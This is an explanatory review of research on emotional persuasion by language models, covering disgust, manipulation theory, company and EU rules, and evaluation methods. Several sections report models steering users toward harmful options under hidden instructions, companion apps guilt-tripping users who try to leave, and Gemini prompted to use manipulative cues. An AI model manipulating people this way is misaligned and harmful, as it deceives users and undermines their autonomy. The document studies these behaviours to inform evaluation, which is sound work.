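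They support this with transcripts from the DebunkBot study. Some people who resisted the chatbot dismissed it as naive, much as they might dismiss a gullible person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Resistance was especially important among those most invested in the conspiracy theory. An average can hide these people, just as an average effect near zero can hide that a disgusting message moved some readers toward its position and others away from it.

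The critique matters especially for emotional appeals. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may accept its statistics but find it absurd when it expresses horror at a slaughterhouse, while one who thinks of it as a friend may respond to the horror and skip the statistics. The average effect of an emotional prompt would then depend on how many of each kind of user the sample included. Researchers could check this by asking people how they think of chatbots, then randomly assigning them to a factual or an emotional version of the same argument.

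## Emotional language written by models and its effect on readers

When language models try to persuade, they rely mostly on reasons and appeal to negative emotions less often than people do. They can write more emotionally on request, but readers often feel a different emotion from the intended one, or none. No published trial seems to have tested whether text that a model wrote to disgust readers changes their moral or political judgments.

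### What models write

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, compared persuasive texts by twelve models on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. They asked for emotional arguments in some prompts and rational ones in others. In a baseline prompt, they asked only for arguments that would change someone's mind. They then used a program to calculate what percentage of each text's words belonged to categories such as anger, sadness and insight.

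The emotional prompt produced more emotional words of most kinds. They made up about one word in nine in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's texts, the highest share of any model. But most models wrote in a more positive than negative tone, and words for anxiety and sadness stayed rare. The highest average for anxiety words was 0.46%, fewer than one word in 200.

Anger followed a different pattern. Models used more angry words with the rational prompt than with the emotional one, and for most models the share of angry words was highest with the baseline prompt. The baseline texts also tended to contain slightly more sadness than the rational ones. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues conclude that models default to rational persuasion, with traces of anger and sadness.

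The evidence for that preference is mixed, because the baseline texts had the fewest emotional words but also the fewest words associated with thinking. The emotional prompt produced more thinking words than the rational one, so the word categories may not separate the two styles well. Counting words also doesn't distinguish a description of angry protesters from an attempt to make the reader angry. The researchers did not count words for disgust.

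*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments by Claude 3 Opus with equally persuasive ones by people. The model used more moral language, but the balance of positive and negative words was almost identical. Words about degradation, the moral category nearest to disgust, averaged 0.91 per argument for the model and 0.75 for people, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .21). The analysis also seems to count each of the model's arguments three times, since four prompts on 56 claims give 224 arguments and the sample has 672. This would make differences look more certain than they are, so the evidence for a difference in degradation words is even weaker than the p-value suggests.

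People seldom ask a chatbot to persuade them, so its style in ordinary conversation matters too. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations about questions from four Reddit forums, with models playing both the user and the assistant. The five assistants included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model checked their replies for 40 persuasion techniques and found at least one in all but three of 7,657 replies. However, the list is so broad that almost any reasoned answer would contain one.

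Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to negative emotion were 10.3 percentage points more common in the Reddit comments, and only people made threats. Telling the models to be persuasive raised their use of logical appeals to 77.4%.

The subject of the conversation made a large difference. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall, and appeals to positive emotion were also more common. A user with a painful problem is therefore likely to get a reply that is emotional but comforting. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion about 11 points more often than the average model. Poungpeth and colleagues did not include subjects such as slaughterhouses or sewage, where a factual answer might itself be disgusting.

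### Adding emotion to bad arguments

Unlike these studies, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) measured what readers felt, in an experiment on logical fallacies, which are arguments whose reasons don't support their conclusions. One such argument is that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them. A model made this argument emotional by adding a sentence that invited readers to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room, without changing the faulty reasoning.

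The researchers started with 200 short fallacious arguments, mostly textbook examples, and had models write four emotional versions of each. They randomly chose the target emotion, the models, and whether the model would add a personal story or a mental image or substitute loaded words. Three people rated each of the 1,000 texts. The raters were native English speakers in the United States or Britain who had completed higher education. They identified the fallacy from a list of five (or chose "none"), rated how convincing the argument was, and named the emotion they felt most strongly.

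#### What the fall in F1 means

The researchers scored fallacy detection with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a rater's answers in a category that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the rater finds. Suppose 40 arguments are circular, and a rater labels 30 arguments circular and is right about 20 of them. Precision is 20/30, or 0.67, and recall is 20/40, or 0.50. Then:

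F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

The average F1 score across the categories, where a perfect rater would score 1, was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a drop of 14.5%.

Readers still labelled about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional ones as fallacious, so much of the fall in F1 must come from readers naming the wrong fallacy. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. The arguments were very weak, and 59% of all ratings were "not convincing at all".

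The fallacies may have become harder to identify simply because the models changed the text, since any change to a short textbook example might make its structure less obvious. The experiment had no neutral rewrites for comparison, in which a model added an unemotional sentence or swapped in unemotional words. For three of the four models, readers did worst with loaded words, which lengthened the arguments least but altered the original wording.

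#### The result for disgust

Readers who felt disgusted rated the arguments about 0.16 standard deviations less convincing than readers who felt no emotion did (p = .003). Readers who felt angry also gave lower ratings. Readers who felt fear, enjoyment or sadness gave ratings about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who felt no emotion.

Disgust did not seem to impair readers' reasoning either. Disgusted readers had an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.44 for those who felt no emotion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Frightened readers scored only 0.28, but fear was the emotion readers reported least often.

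These comparisons are correlational, because the researchers grouped readers by the emotion they reported and not by the emotion the text was meant to evoke. A bad argument can cause disgust. The instructions to raters included the example argument that a maths teacher can't know much because she is fat. A reader might well find that both disgusting and unconvincing because it is cruel and stupid. Greschner and Klinger's finding about anger has the same problem.

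The researchers had good reason not to rely on the intended emotion, because raters in a preliminary test recognized it in only 21% to 48% of texts, depending on which of the four models had written them. In the main study, readers reported no emotion in almost half of their ratings, and those who read the same text rarely agreed on emotion. Their average kappa was 0.078 for emotion and 0.303 for fallacies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

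The choice of techniques probably made disgust especially hard to evoke. The researchers had also tried vivid, sensory language, and one rewrite described rot festering in the halls of the Catholic Church. They dropped this technique because it changed the underlying reasoning in about a quarter of the rewrites they checked. They also told models not to use emotionally charged words in sentences added to tell stories or create mental images. These choices made the test of logic cleaner but excluded the kind of writing most likely to disgust readers.

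An earlier experiment tested emotion in general. According to Chen, Greschner and colleagues, Chen and Eger used GPT-4o to add emotion to arguments or remove it. In more than half of cases, this did not change how convincing the arguments were. When it did, emotion was more likely to help than to hurt.

### Frightening warnings and exaggerated explanations

Models seem better at evoking an emotion when the subject already lends itself to it. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025), 480 smokers each read one of five messages written by ChatGPT, assigned at random. Four warned against smoking, using either threats or humour, and the fifth described how tobacco plants grow. Both kinds of warning made smokers more afraid, and made smoking seem riskier, than the message about plants did.

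Even the humorous warnings raised fear, so some of the effect probably came from reminding smokers of the danger. To isolate the effect of emotion, the researchers would have needed an unemotional warning with the same facts. Both kinds of warning also made smokers feel that their freedom was threatened, which can lead people to resist a message.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emphatic language affects decisions. In the experiment, 320 people judged from a few facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language.

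Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = .44), although the researchers had expected the more persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate. They did find evidence that explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. However, unlike a reader whom a chatbot persuades to oppose a policy, participants learned after every answer whether they had been correct, so they had a chance to recognize the exaggeration.

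The extreme explanations also differed from the neutral ones in ways other than emotion, and few people have strong feelings about a stranger's exam results. Two studies, by Simchon and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, are more relevant. Marusich and colleagues summarize them as suggesting that emotional messages from models persuade people less than logical ones do.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

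A model can also use emotion over a whole conversation to pursue an aim the user doesn't know about. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The first was meant to help the user. The second had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same instruction and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, including guilt trips.

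Some participants chose between products, such as fitness trackers. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. They could deal with it constructively, withdraw, vent their feelings or blame themselves. They rated the four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives the helpful assistant's figure as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, but both are well below 60%.

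The list of tactics therefore made no clear difference. The second assistant also had instructions to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities, and may have found similar tactics without the list, so this result doesn't show that emotional tactics are useless. The comparison with the helpful assistant doesn't isolate the effect of emotion either, because that assistant gave the opposite advice, and someone may follow ten turns of bad advice without feeling anything.

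The third assistant rarely tried to make people feel bad. Guilt trips appeared in 5.1% of its replies in the emotional scenarios and 2.4% in the financial ones. It used a tactic called pleasure induction much more often, in 45.8% and 29.8% of replies respectively. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of people found the second assistant helpful, almost the same as for the genuinely helpful one (87.1%), and fewer than a tenth mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

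All the scenarios were hypothetical, and participants acted on behalf of an imaginary user, so they may have given up their first choice more readily than they would have in a quarrel with their own friend.

### Companion apps and saying goodbye

The best evidence of emotional pressure in commercial products comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanges four messages with the companion and then says goodbye, and they collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app.

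Flourish, a wellness app, never responded manipulatively. Across the other five apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one emotional tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such replies are part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appear after so short a conversation. This doesn't show that the companies designed the replies to keep people talking. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character with a clingy or possessive personality might respond this way without any instruction about goodbyes.

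De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, based on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The replies were the same as in the first experiment, except that the researchers made the neutral one less warm.

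| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Offers to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

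All five tactics kept people talking for longer. The most effective one held back a piece of information that people stayed to hear, which is hardly an emotional appeal. The reply most obviously designed to cause guilt, in which Jessie begged the user not to leave, had the smallest effect. It also made people much more inclined to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did (d = 0.80).

Participants' ratings of their own feelings are consistent with this. In a mediation analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the offer of one more thing, and anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each of the five tactics. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. However, participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended. As De Freitas and colleagues point out, 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion may also be too short for guilt to develop, so the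 finding about guilt may not apply to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

People who kept chatting had not necessarily changed their minds. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. Others pushed back, including one who told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". That person counts as more engaged, but the plea had not persuaded them. Keeping users in the conversation might still help a persuader by allowing time for more arguments, but the study did not test whether those arguments would work.

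### The missing trial of disgust

A direct test would randomly assign people to read either a disgusting text by a model or a matched text that isn't disgusting, and compare their moral or political judgments. Nobody seems to have published one. Even Hackenburg and colleagues' trial of eight persuasion strategies included no prompt telling the model to evoke disgust.

Chen, Greschner and colleagues came closest to testing this, because 126 of their 800 emotional rewrites, chosen at random, were attempts to evoke disgust. They did not report how convincing those 126 texts were as a group, but other researchers could calculate it from the public data. By a rough calculation, a comparison with the other rewrites could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but would probably miss an effect as small as Landy and Goodwin's 0.11. It would also measure how convincing people find a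 weak argument, not how harshly they judge a person or a policy.

Experiments with disgust messages written by people, such as the one by Carfora and colleagues on meat, are also partly relevant. A description of rotten meat probably has much the same effect whether a person or a model wrote it, provided that readers don't know or don't care which. It is less certain that a model told to write something disgusting would succeed, given how often readers missed the intended emotion in text written by models.

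The direct test would also have to be very large. If a model's text raised disgust by 0.28 standard deviations, as Clifford and Jerit's news story did, and each standard deviation of disgust again made judgments harsher by 0.2, the text would shift judgments by only 0.056 standard deviations. Detecting that shift would require about 5,000 people in each group. Trials of political chatbots have recruited that many, but no experiment on disgust and moral judgment described so far has recruited nearly as many.

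## When an emotional appeal counts as manipulation

Most philosophers who have written on manipulation do not think that evoking disgust or pity is manipulative in itself. Some think it becomes manipulative when it makes people reason worse, others when the feeling does not fit the facts, and others when the persuader does not care whether people have good reasons. AI companies and the European Union also define manipulation in different ways, and under some of their rules an appeal can count as manipulation even if it changes nobody's mind.

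Suppose someone thinking of giving up pork asks a chatbot what pig farms are like. The chatbot describes a shed where sows stand in crates too narrow to turn around in, ammonia stings the eyes, and a bucket by the door holds the piglets that died overnight. The user feels sick, pities the pigs, and cooks lentils instead of pork. Every detail is true, and farms like this produce most of the pork in the user's local shops.

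### Appeals that bypass or weaken reasoning

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which forces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that hardly anything would count as manipulation if, as this contrast suggests, it had to bypass reasoning altogether. Subliminal advertising would count if it worked as well as people imagine. But the user who cooks lentils has thought about what they are doing, and so, usually, have people who give in to a guilt trip.

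Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The influence of the shed description is not hidden in this sense, because the user can see that the description is grim and guess what effect it might have. But suppose a company that sells plant-based sausages runs the chatbot and has not told the user. Belohrad, who thinks manipulators always hide their real intentions, would have grounds to suspect manipulation even though every word is true. Guilt trips and nagging are a difficulty for both views, because people usually notice them and know what the other person wants.

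Another definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not seem manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. Neither does asking someone to imagine being treated the way they plan to treat someone else. One could reply that emotions are part of good reasoning, but then the definition no longer distinguishes manipulative emotional appeals from other ones.

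A more promising version holds that manipulation makes reasoning worse without bypassing it. Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons in order to make them respond badly to those reasons. Whether the description of the shed has this effect is partly an empirical question, since disgusting details can displace others in people's memory, as Clifford and Jerit's photographs did. If the user remembers the dead piglets but forgets that the chatbot also mentioned farms without crates, the description has made their reasoning worse, although the chatbot said nothing false. (On Renzo's account this would be manipulation only if it were intentional.)

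The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further problem that there are several kinds of reason. A user so upset that they ignore the price of lentils and their own need for protein may respond worse to reasons of self-interest but better to moral ones.

### Feelings that fit the facts

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats beliefs, desires and emotions as each having their own standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On this view, manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short in one of these ways, so evoking an emotion that fits the facts is not manipulative, however unpleasant the emotion.

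On this account, the chatbot does nothing wrong by making the user pity the sows, since they are suffering and the user asked about them. It would do something wrong if it described the worst farm in the country and implied that it was typical. Pity would still fit the pigs on that farm, but the user would also feel it when thinking about pork from other farms, and would be wrong about how most pigs live.

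The account also separates the two kinds of disgust in the experiments. Incidental disgust nearly always fails the test, so a chatbot that described rotten meat to put the user in a bad mood before an unrelated question would be attempting manipulation, even if it had little effect. Integral disgust can pass if disgust is the right response to the thing in question.

Guilt is harder to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about a plan that is seriously immoral. So a chatbot that makes the user feel guilty about buying this pork is evoking a fitting emotion if the purchase is wrong, and guilt-tripping them if it is not. People who disagree about the ethics of meat will therefore disagree about whether the same sentence is manipulative, and an evaluator cannot settle the matter without taking a side.

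Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation depends on what the persuader believes. Noggle (1996) and Mills hold that manipulators offer reasons they consider bad, so an activist who sincerely believes that horror is the right response to a pig farm is not manipulating anyone. Hanna holds that the mental state the persuader induces must actually be faulty, whatever the persuader believes. Hanna's standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, because it is unclear whether a language model considers anything a bad reason.

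Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. If chatbots feel nothing, any emotional appeal they make would fail this condition, even one that accurately describes a farm.

The main objection to Noggle's original account is that some manipulation seems to work by pressure rather than trickery. Suppose the chatbot mentions the crates every time the user asks for a recipe, until the user gives up pork just to make it stop. The user has no false belief and need not feel any unfitting emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such cases. In the newer version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and people who give in to pressure make a mistake by acting against their own better judgment. Other philosophers accept two kinds of manipulation, trickery and pressure. Companion apps that beg users not to leave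 seem to use both, because the pleading evokes guilt that users have little reason to feel and makes it awkward to go.

### Persuaders who do not care about reasons

In a 2022 paper, Klenk argues that people manipulate when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. They don't have to intend to mislead anyone. A salesperson who will say whatever closes the sale is manipulative by this definition, even when the most effective thing to say is true.

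On this view, we cannot tell whether the description of the shed is manipulative just by reading it. The chatbot was manipulating the user if it gave those details because users who read about dead piglets are the most likely to stop eating pork, but not if it gave them because they answer the user's question. Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to the manipulative chatbot when they had a model pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, regardless of whether it gave the user good reasons.

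It may seem odd to call an accurate and relevant answer manipulative because of how a system selected it. Klenk could reply that the answer was accurate only by luck, since the same system would have sent a misleading one if that had scored higher.

This account has the advantage of not requiring chatbots to have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary algorithm that tests website designs and keeps those that increase sales or votes for a candidate. It might end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires intent, the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, which many people will find hard to accept. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like". Another option is to blame designers who did not take enough care to prevent such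 influence.

Manne provides a precedent for loosening the requirement of conscious intention in the human case. In her example, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and seem meant to, although Joan does not consciously intend this.

### The dispute over disgust as a moral guide

To apply Noggle's test to disgust, we have to know when disgust is a fitting response. It clearly is for spoiled food, but philosophers disagree about whether disgust ever shows that something is morally wrong.

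Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an unreliable guide to what is wrong. Drawing on Rozin's research, she describes it as a wish to avoid contamination and reminders that humans are animals, rather than a response to harm. People have repeatedly projected disgust onto groups they wanted to subordinate, including Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes. Nussbaum thinks anger is a better basis for law, because an angry person claims that someone has done wrong, and others can examine that claim. In *Yuck!* (2011), Daniel Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from the evolution of disgust. A system that protects people from poison and parasites should produce many false alarms, since missing a real danger does more harm than avoiding something harmless. Kelly concludes that people should give disgust no weight as evidence that something is wrong.

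Leon Kass defended the opposite view in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He accepts that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he argues that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples include father-daughter incest and eating human flesh. Most people are more certain that these acts are wrong than they are of any argument for why, and Kass does not think this is a reason to distrust their horror.

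The trouble with Kass's position is that wise and bigoted repugnance feel the same. Interracial marriage once revolted many Americans, who were just as sure they were right. Telling the two apart requires another test, such as whether anyone is harmed or degraded, and the judgment then depends mostly on that test. Disgust could still be a useful prompt to look more closely.

A muddy outdoor pig farm might disgust a visitor more than a spotless shed full of crates, although the pigs in the shed are worse off. Disgust at mud and dung is a response to poor hygiene rather than to suffering, so it is a poor guide to whether a farm is cruel. On Nussbaum's view, a chatbot raising the moral question should evoke pity for the pigs or anger at the farmer, and leave out the smell. Kass's view allows that the user's disgust at the crates might be a way of recognizing that something is wrong.

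The plan to halve meat inspections is an easier case. Inspectors look for contamination, so disgust at a contaminated side of beef fits the subject even if Nussbaum is right. The result of Noggle's test would then depend on whether the description is accurate and typical, and whether the disgust is out of proportion to the risk.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. By its definitions, manipulation always involves process harm, because it tries to subvert people's ability to think for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or an action and the change is bad for the person.

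Suppose the chatbot presents the worst farm in the country as typical, and the user switches to a cheap and healthy diet of lentils. There is process harm but probably no outcome harm, and the user may even be better off. If the user sees through the description and buys the pork anyway, there is also only process harm. An accurate description could lead someone to give up meat and become anaemic, which is a bad outcome without manipulation.

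An attempt that fails still counts for Akbulut and colleagues, partly for practical reasons. Before releasing a model, a company can observe what it writes more reliably than what it will do to people. If manipulative language turned out to predict bad outcomes, companies could use it as an early warning. (Whether it does is a question for the next section.)

It is less clear that a failed attempt *harms* anyone, since a user who laughs at a clumsy guilt trip is no worse off. The attempt seems to wrong the user rather than harm them, much as a lie wrongs someone who does not believe it. One explanation, from Mills, is that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and do not care whether the reasons are good. They therefore treat the other person as a device to operate and not as someone to reason with, even when the attempt fails. Gibert rejects this kind of explanation and holds that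 manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so a failed guilt trip would be wrong only if it infringed one of the user's rights.

Most philosophers also think that manipulation can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who manipulates someone to keep them from returning to an abusive partner. This may be right overall, though it would be better to find another way. Someone who thinks factory farming is a moral catastrophe might defend a chatbot's misleading description of a pig farm on the same grounds. But the friend is helping someone stick to a decision they have already made, whereas the chatbot would be making the decision for the user. Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

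*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind blog post announcing the research by Akbulut and colleagues, draws the line differently than they do. It contrasts using facts to help people choose in their own interest with exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". This makes a bad outcome part of the definition. It also leaves no obvious place for the accurate description of the shed, which evokes strong emotion without tricking anyone.

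### Company and legal rules

The rules differ in what they regulate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describe how the companies' models should behave. Google DeepMind's capability level for harmful manipulation concerns what a model could do if someone misused it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. The table shows how each would probably apply to the pig farm example, though none of them mentions pig farms.

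| Rule | Accurate description, in answer to a question | Worst farm presented as typical | Misleading description that changes nobody's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Not allowed | Still a breach |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed, normally without taking sides | Not allowed by default | Still a breach |
| Google DeepMind's capability level | Not relevant | Relevant only if the model could cause severe harm this way | Suggests that the capability is limited |
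| Article 5 of the AI Act | Allowed | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Probably allowed |

#### Anthropic

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models to appeal to people's emotions only when this is accurate and relevant. They must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. The first requirement closely resembles Noggle's idea of a fitting emotion. Anthropic also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, which is closer to the theory of hidden influence.

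Relevance matters as much as accuracy. The description of the shed is relevant to someone who asks what pig farms are like, but much less so to someone who asks how long to roast pork. The rule does not specify how graphic an accurate description may be. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and accepts that this makes its models' behaviour less predictable.

#### OpenAI

The Model Spec of October 2025 says that OpenAI's models must never try to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints as forms of steering. This rule is broader than a ban on evoking unfitting emotions, since a chatbot that described only the crates and never mentioned better farms could break it without evoking any feeling. The Model Spec also says that models should generally present the relevant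 considerations on moral questions without taking a stance. In one of its examples of a bad answer, the model urges a user to adopt a dog instead of buying one from a breeder, and OpenAI calls the tone "overly moralistic".

These are defaults, and most persuasion is allowed on request. A user who wrote "Eating pork is fine. Change my mind" could get a one-sided argument. A developer can also change the default. For example, an animal charity could build a chatbot that always argues against meat, and its users might not know about the instruction. The model would serve the charity's agenda rather than its own. A separate rule restricts extreme gore to suitable contexts, such as news or science, which might limit how the model describes a slaughterhouse.

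OpenAI is stricter about politics. Its models must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and neither users nor developers can override this. The rule restricts targeting more than emotion. In a referendum on banning crates, a model could write a persuasive speech for the general public, but not a letter playing on young mothers' fears. It also could not tailor its arguments to a user who described himself and asked it to, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

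OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in its *Model Release Notes* are about other things, such as how models should talk to teenagers.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasiveness as a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which severe risks it tests for and what safeguards they require. It said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This does not affect the person who asks about pork, since the framework was never about single conversations. It matters more for the possibility that a model becomes unusually good at changing minds, because rules about how a model should behave do not measure how persuasive it would be if someone bypassed them.

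#### Google DeepMind

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which serves a similar purpose to OpenAI's. According to King, the level is for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Misleading one person who eats pork falls far short of that threshold. Failed attempts at manipulation also count differently here than in Akbulut and colleagues' account of process harm, because they are some evidence that the model lacks the capability.

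#### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when these practices cause significant harm or are likely to. They set a lower bar in their own research, partly because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people could add up to a large harm to society.

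The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 say that harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is transparent and gives people accurate information. The accurate description of the shed would be lawful on that basis. The misleading description might well be deceptive, but it would not cause significant harm by leading someone to switch from pork to lentils.

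Article 5 would be hard to apply to an attempt that changes nobody's mind, because it refers to causing people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. However, the article covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour as well as those that have that effect, which suggests that an attempt could be enough.

The conclusion could change with a different user. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly gives revolting and misleading descriptions of food to a teenager with an eating disorder, who then eats even less. The physical harm could be serious, and the teenager's age and illness could make them vulnerable under the Act. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would forbid the same descriptions whether or not the teenager was harmed.

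## How to test a model for emotional manipulation

Evaluators have to measure both how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt (its propensity), and how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it (its efficacy). These roughly correspond to process harm and outcome harm, and neither measure is a good substitute for the other. In a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, instructions to manipulate made a model use these cues more than three times as often in conversations about public policy, but the model did not change detectably more minds. A suitable trial for disgust would need about as many people.

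### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, either talked to the model for at least five turns or read a set of flip cards, and then gave a final rating. In the policy experiments, some British participants considered whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

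The researchers always gave the model a hidden aim, which was to win the participant over to one side. In the explicit condition, they also told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it no cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group's flip cards also favoured one side. But cards can't answer questions, so some of the model's advantage over them may come from ordinary conversation rather than manipulation.

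The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A belief "flipped" if someone who initially disagreed crossed the midpoint of the scale. It was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, for instance from 60 to 80. The percentages below come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Belief change | Flip cards | Non-explicit | Explicit |
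|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On public policy, a language model acting as a judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit one. Both conditions changed more beliefs than the flip cards did. The two conditions did not differ reliably, but this does not show that manipulation made no difference. The explicit prompt flipped about 4 percentage points more people than the non-explicit one, and a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about −2 to 10. About 70% of replies in the explicit condition contained no cue, which would dilute any effect the cues had.

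The two prompts did differ in the other domains. In finance, the explicit prompt strengthened more people's beliefs than the non-explicit one, but did not reliably flip more. In health, it both strengthened and flipped more beliefs, and the non-explicit prompt strengthened fewer than the flip cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safety rules on health made its conversations duller and kept it close to its instructions. The health cards, which imitated reviews by focus group members, were also unusually persuasive.

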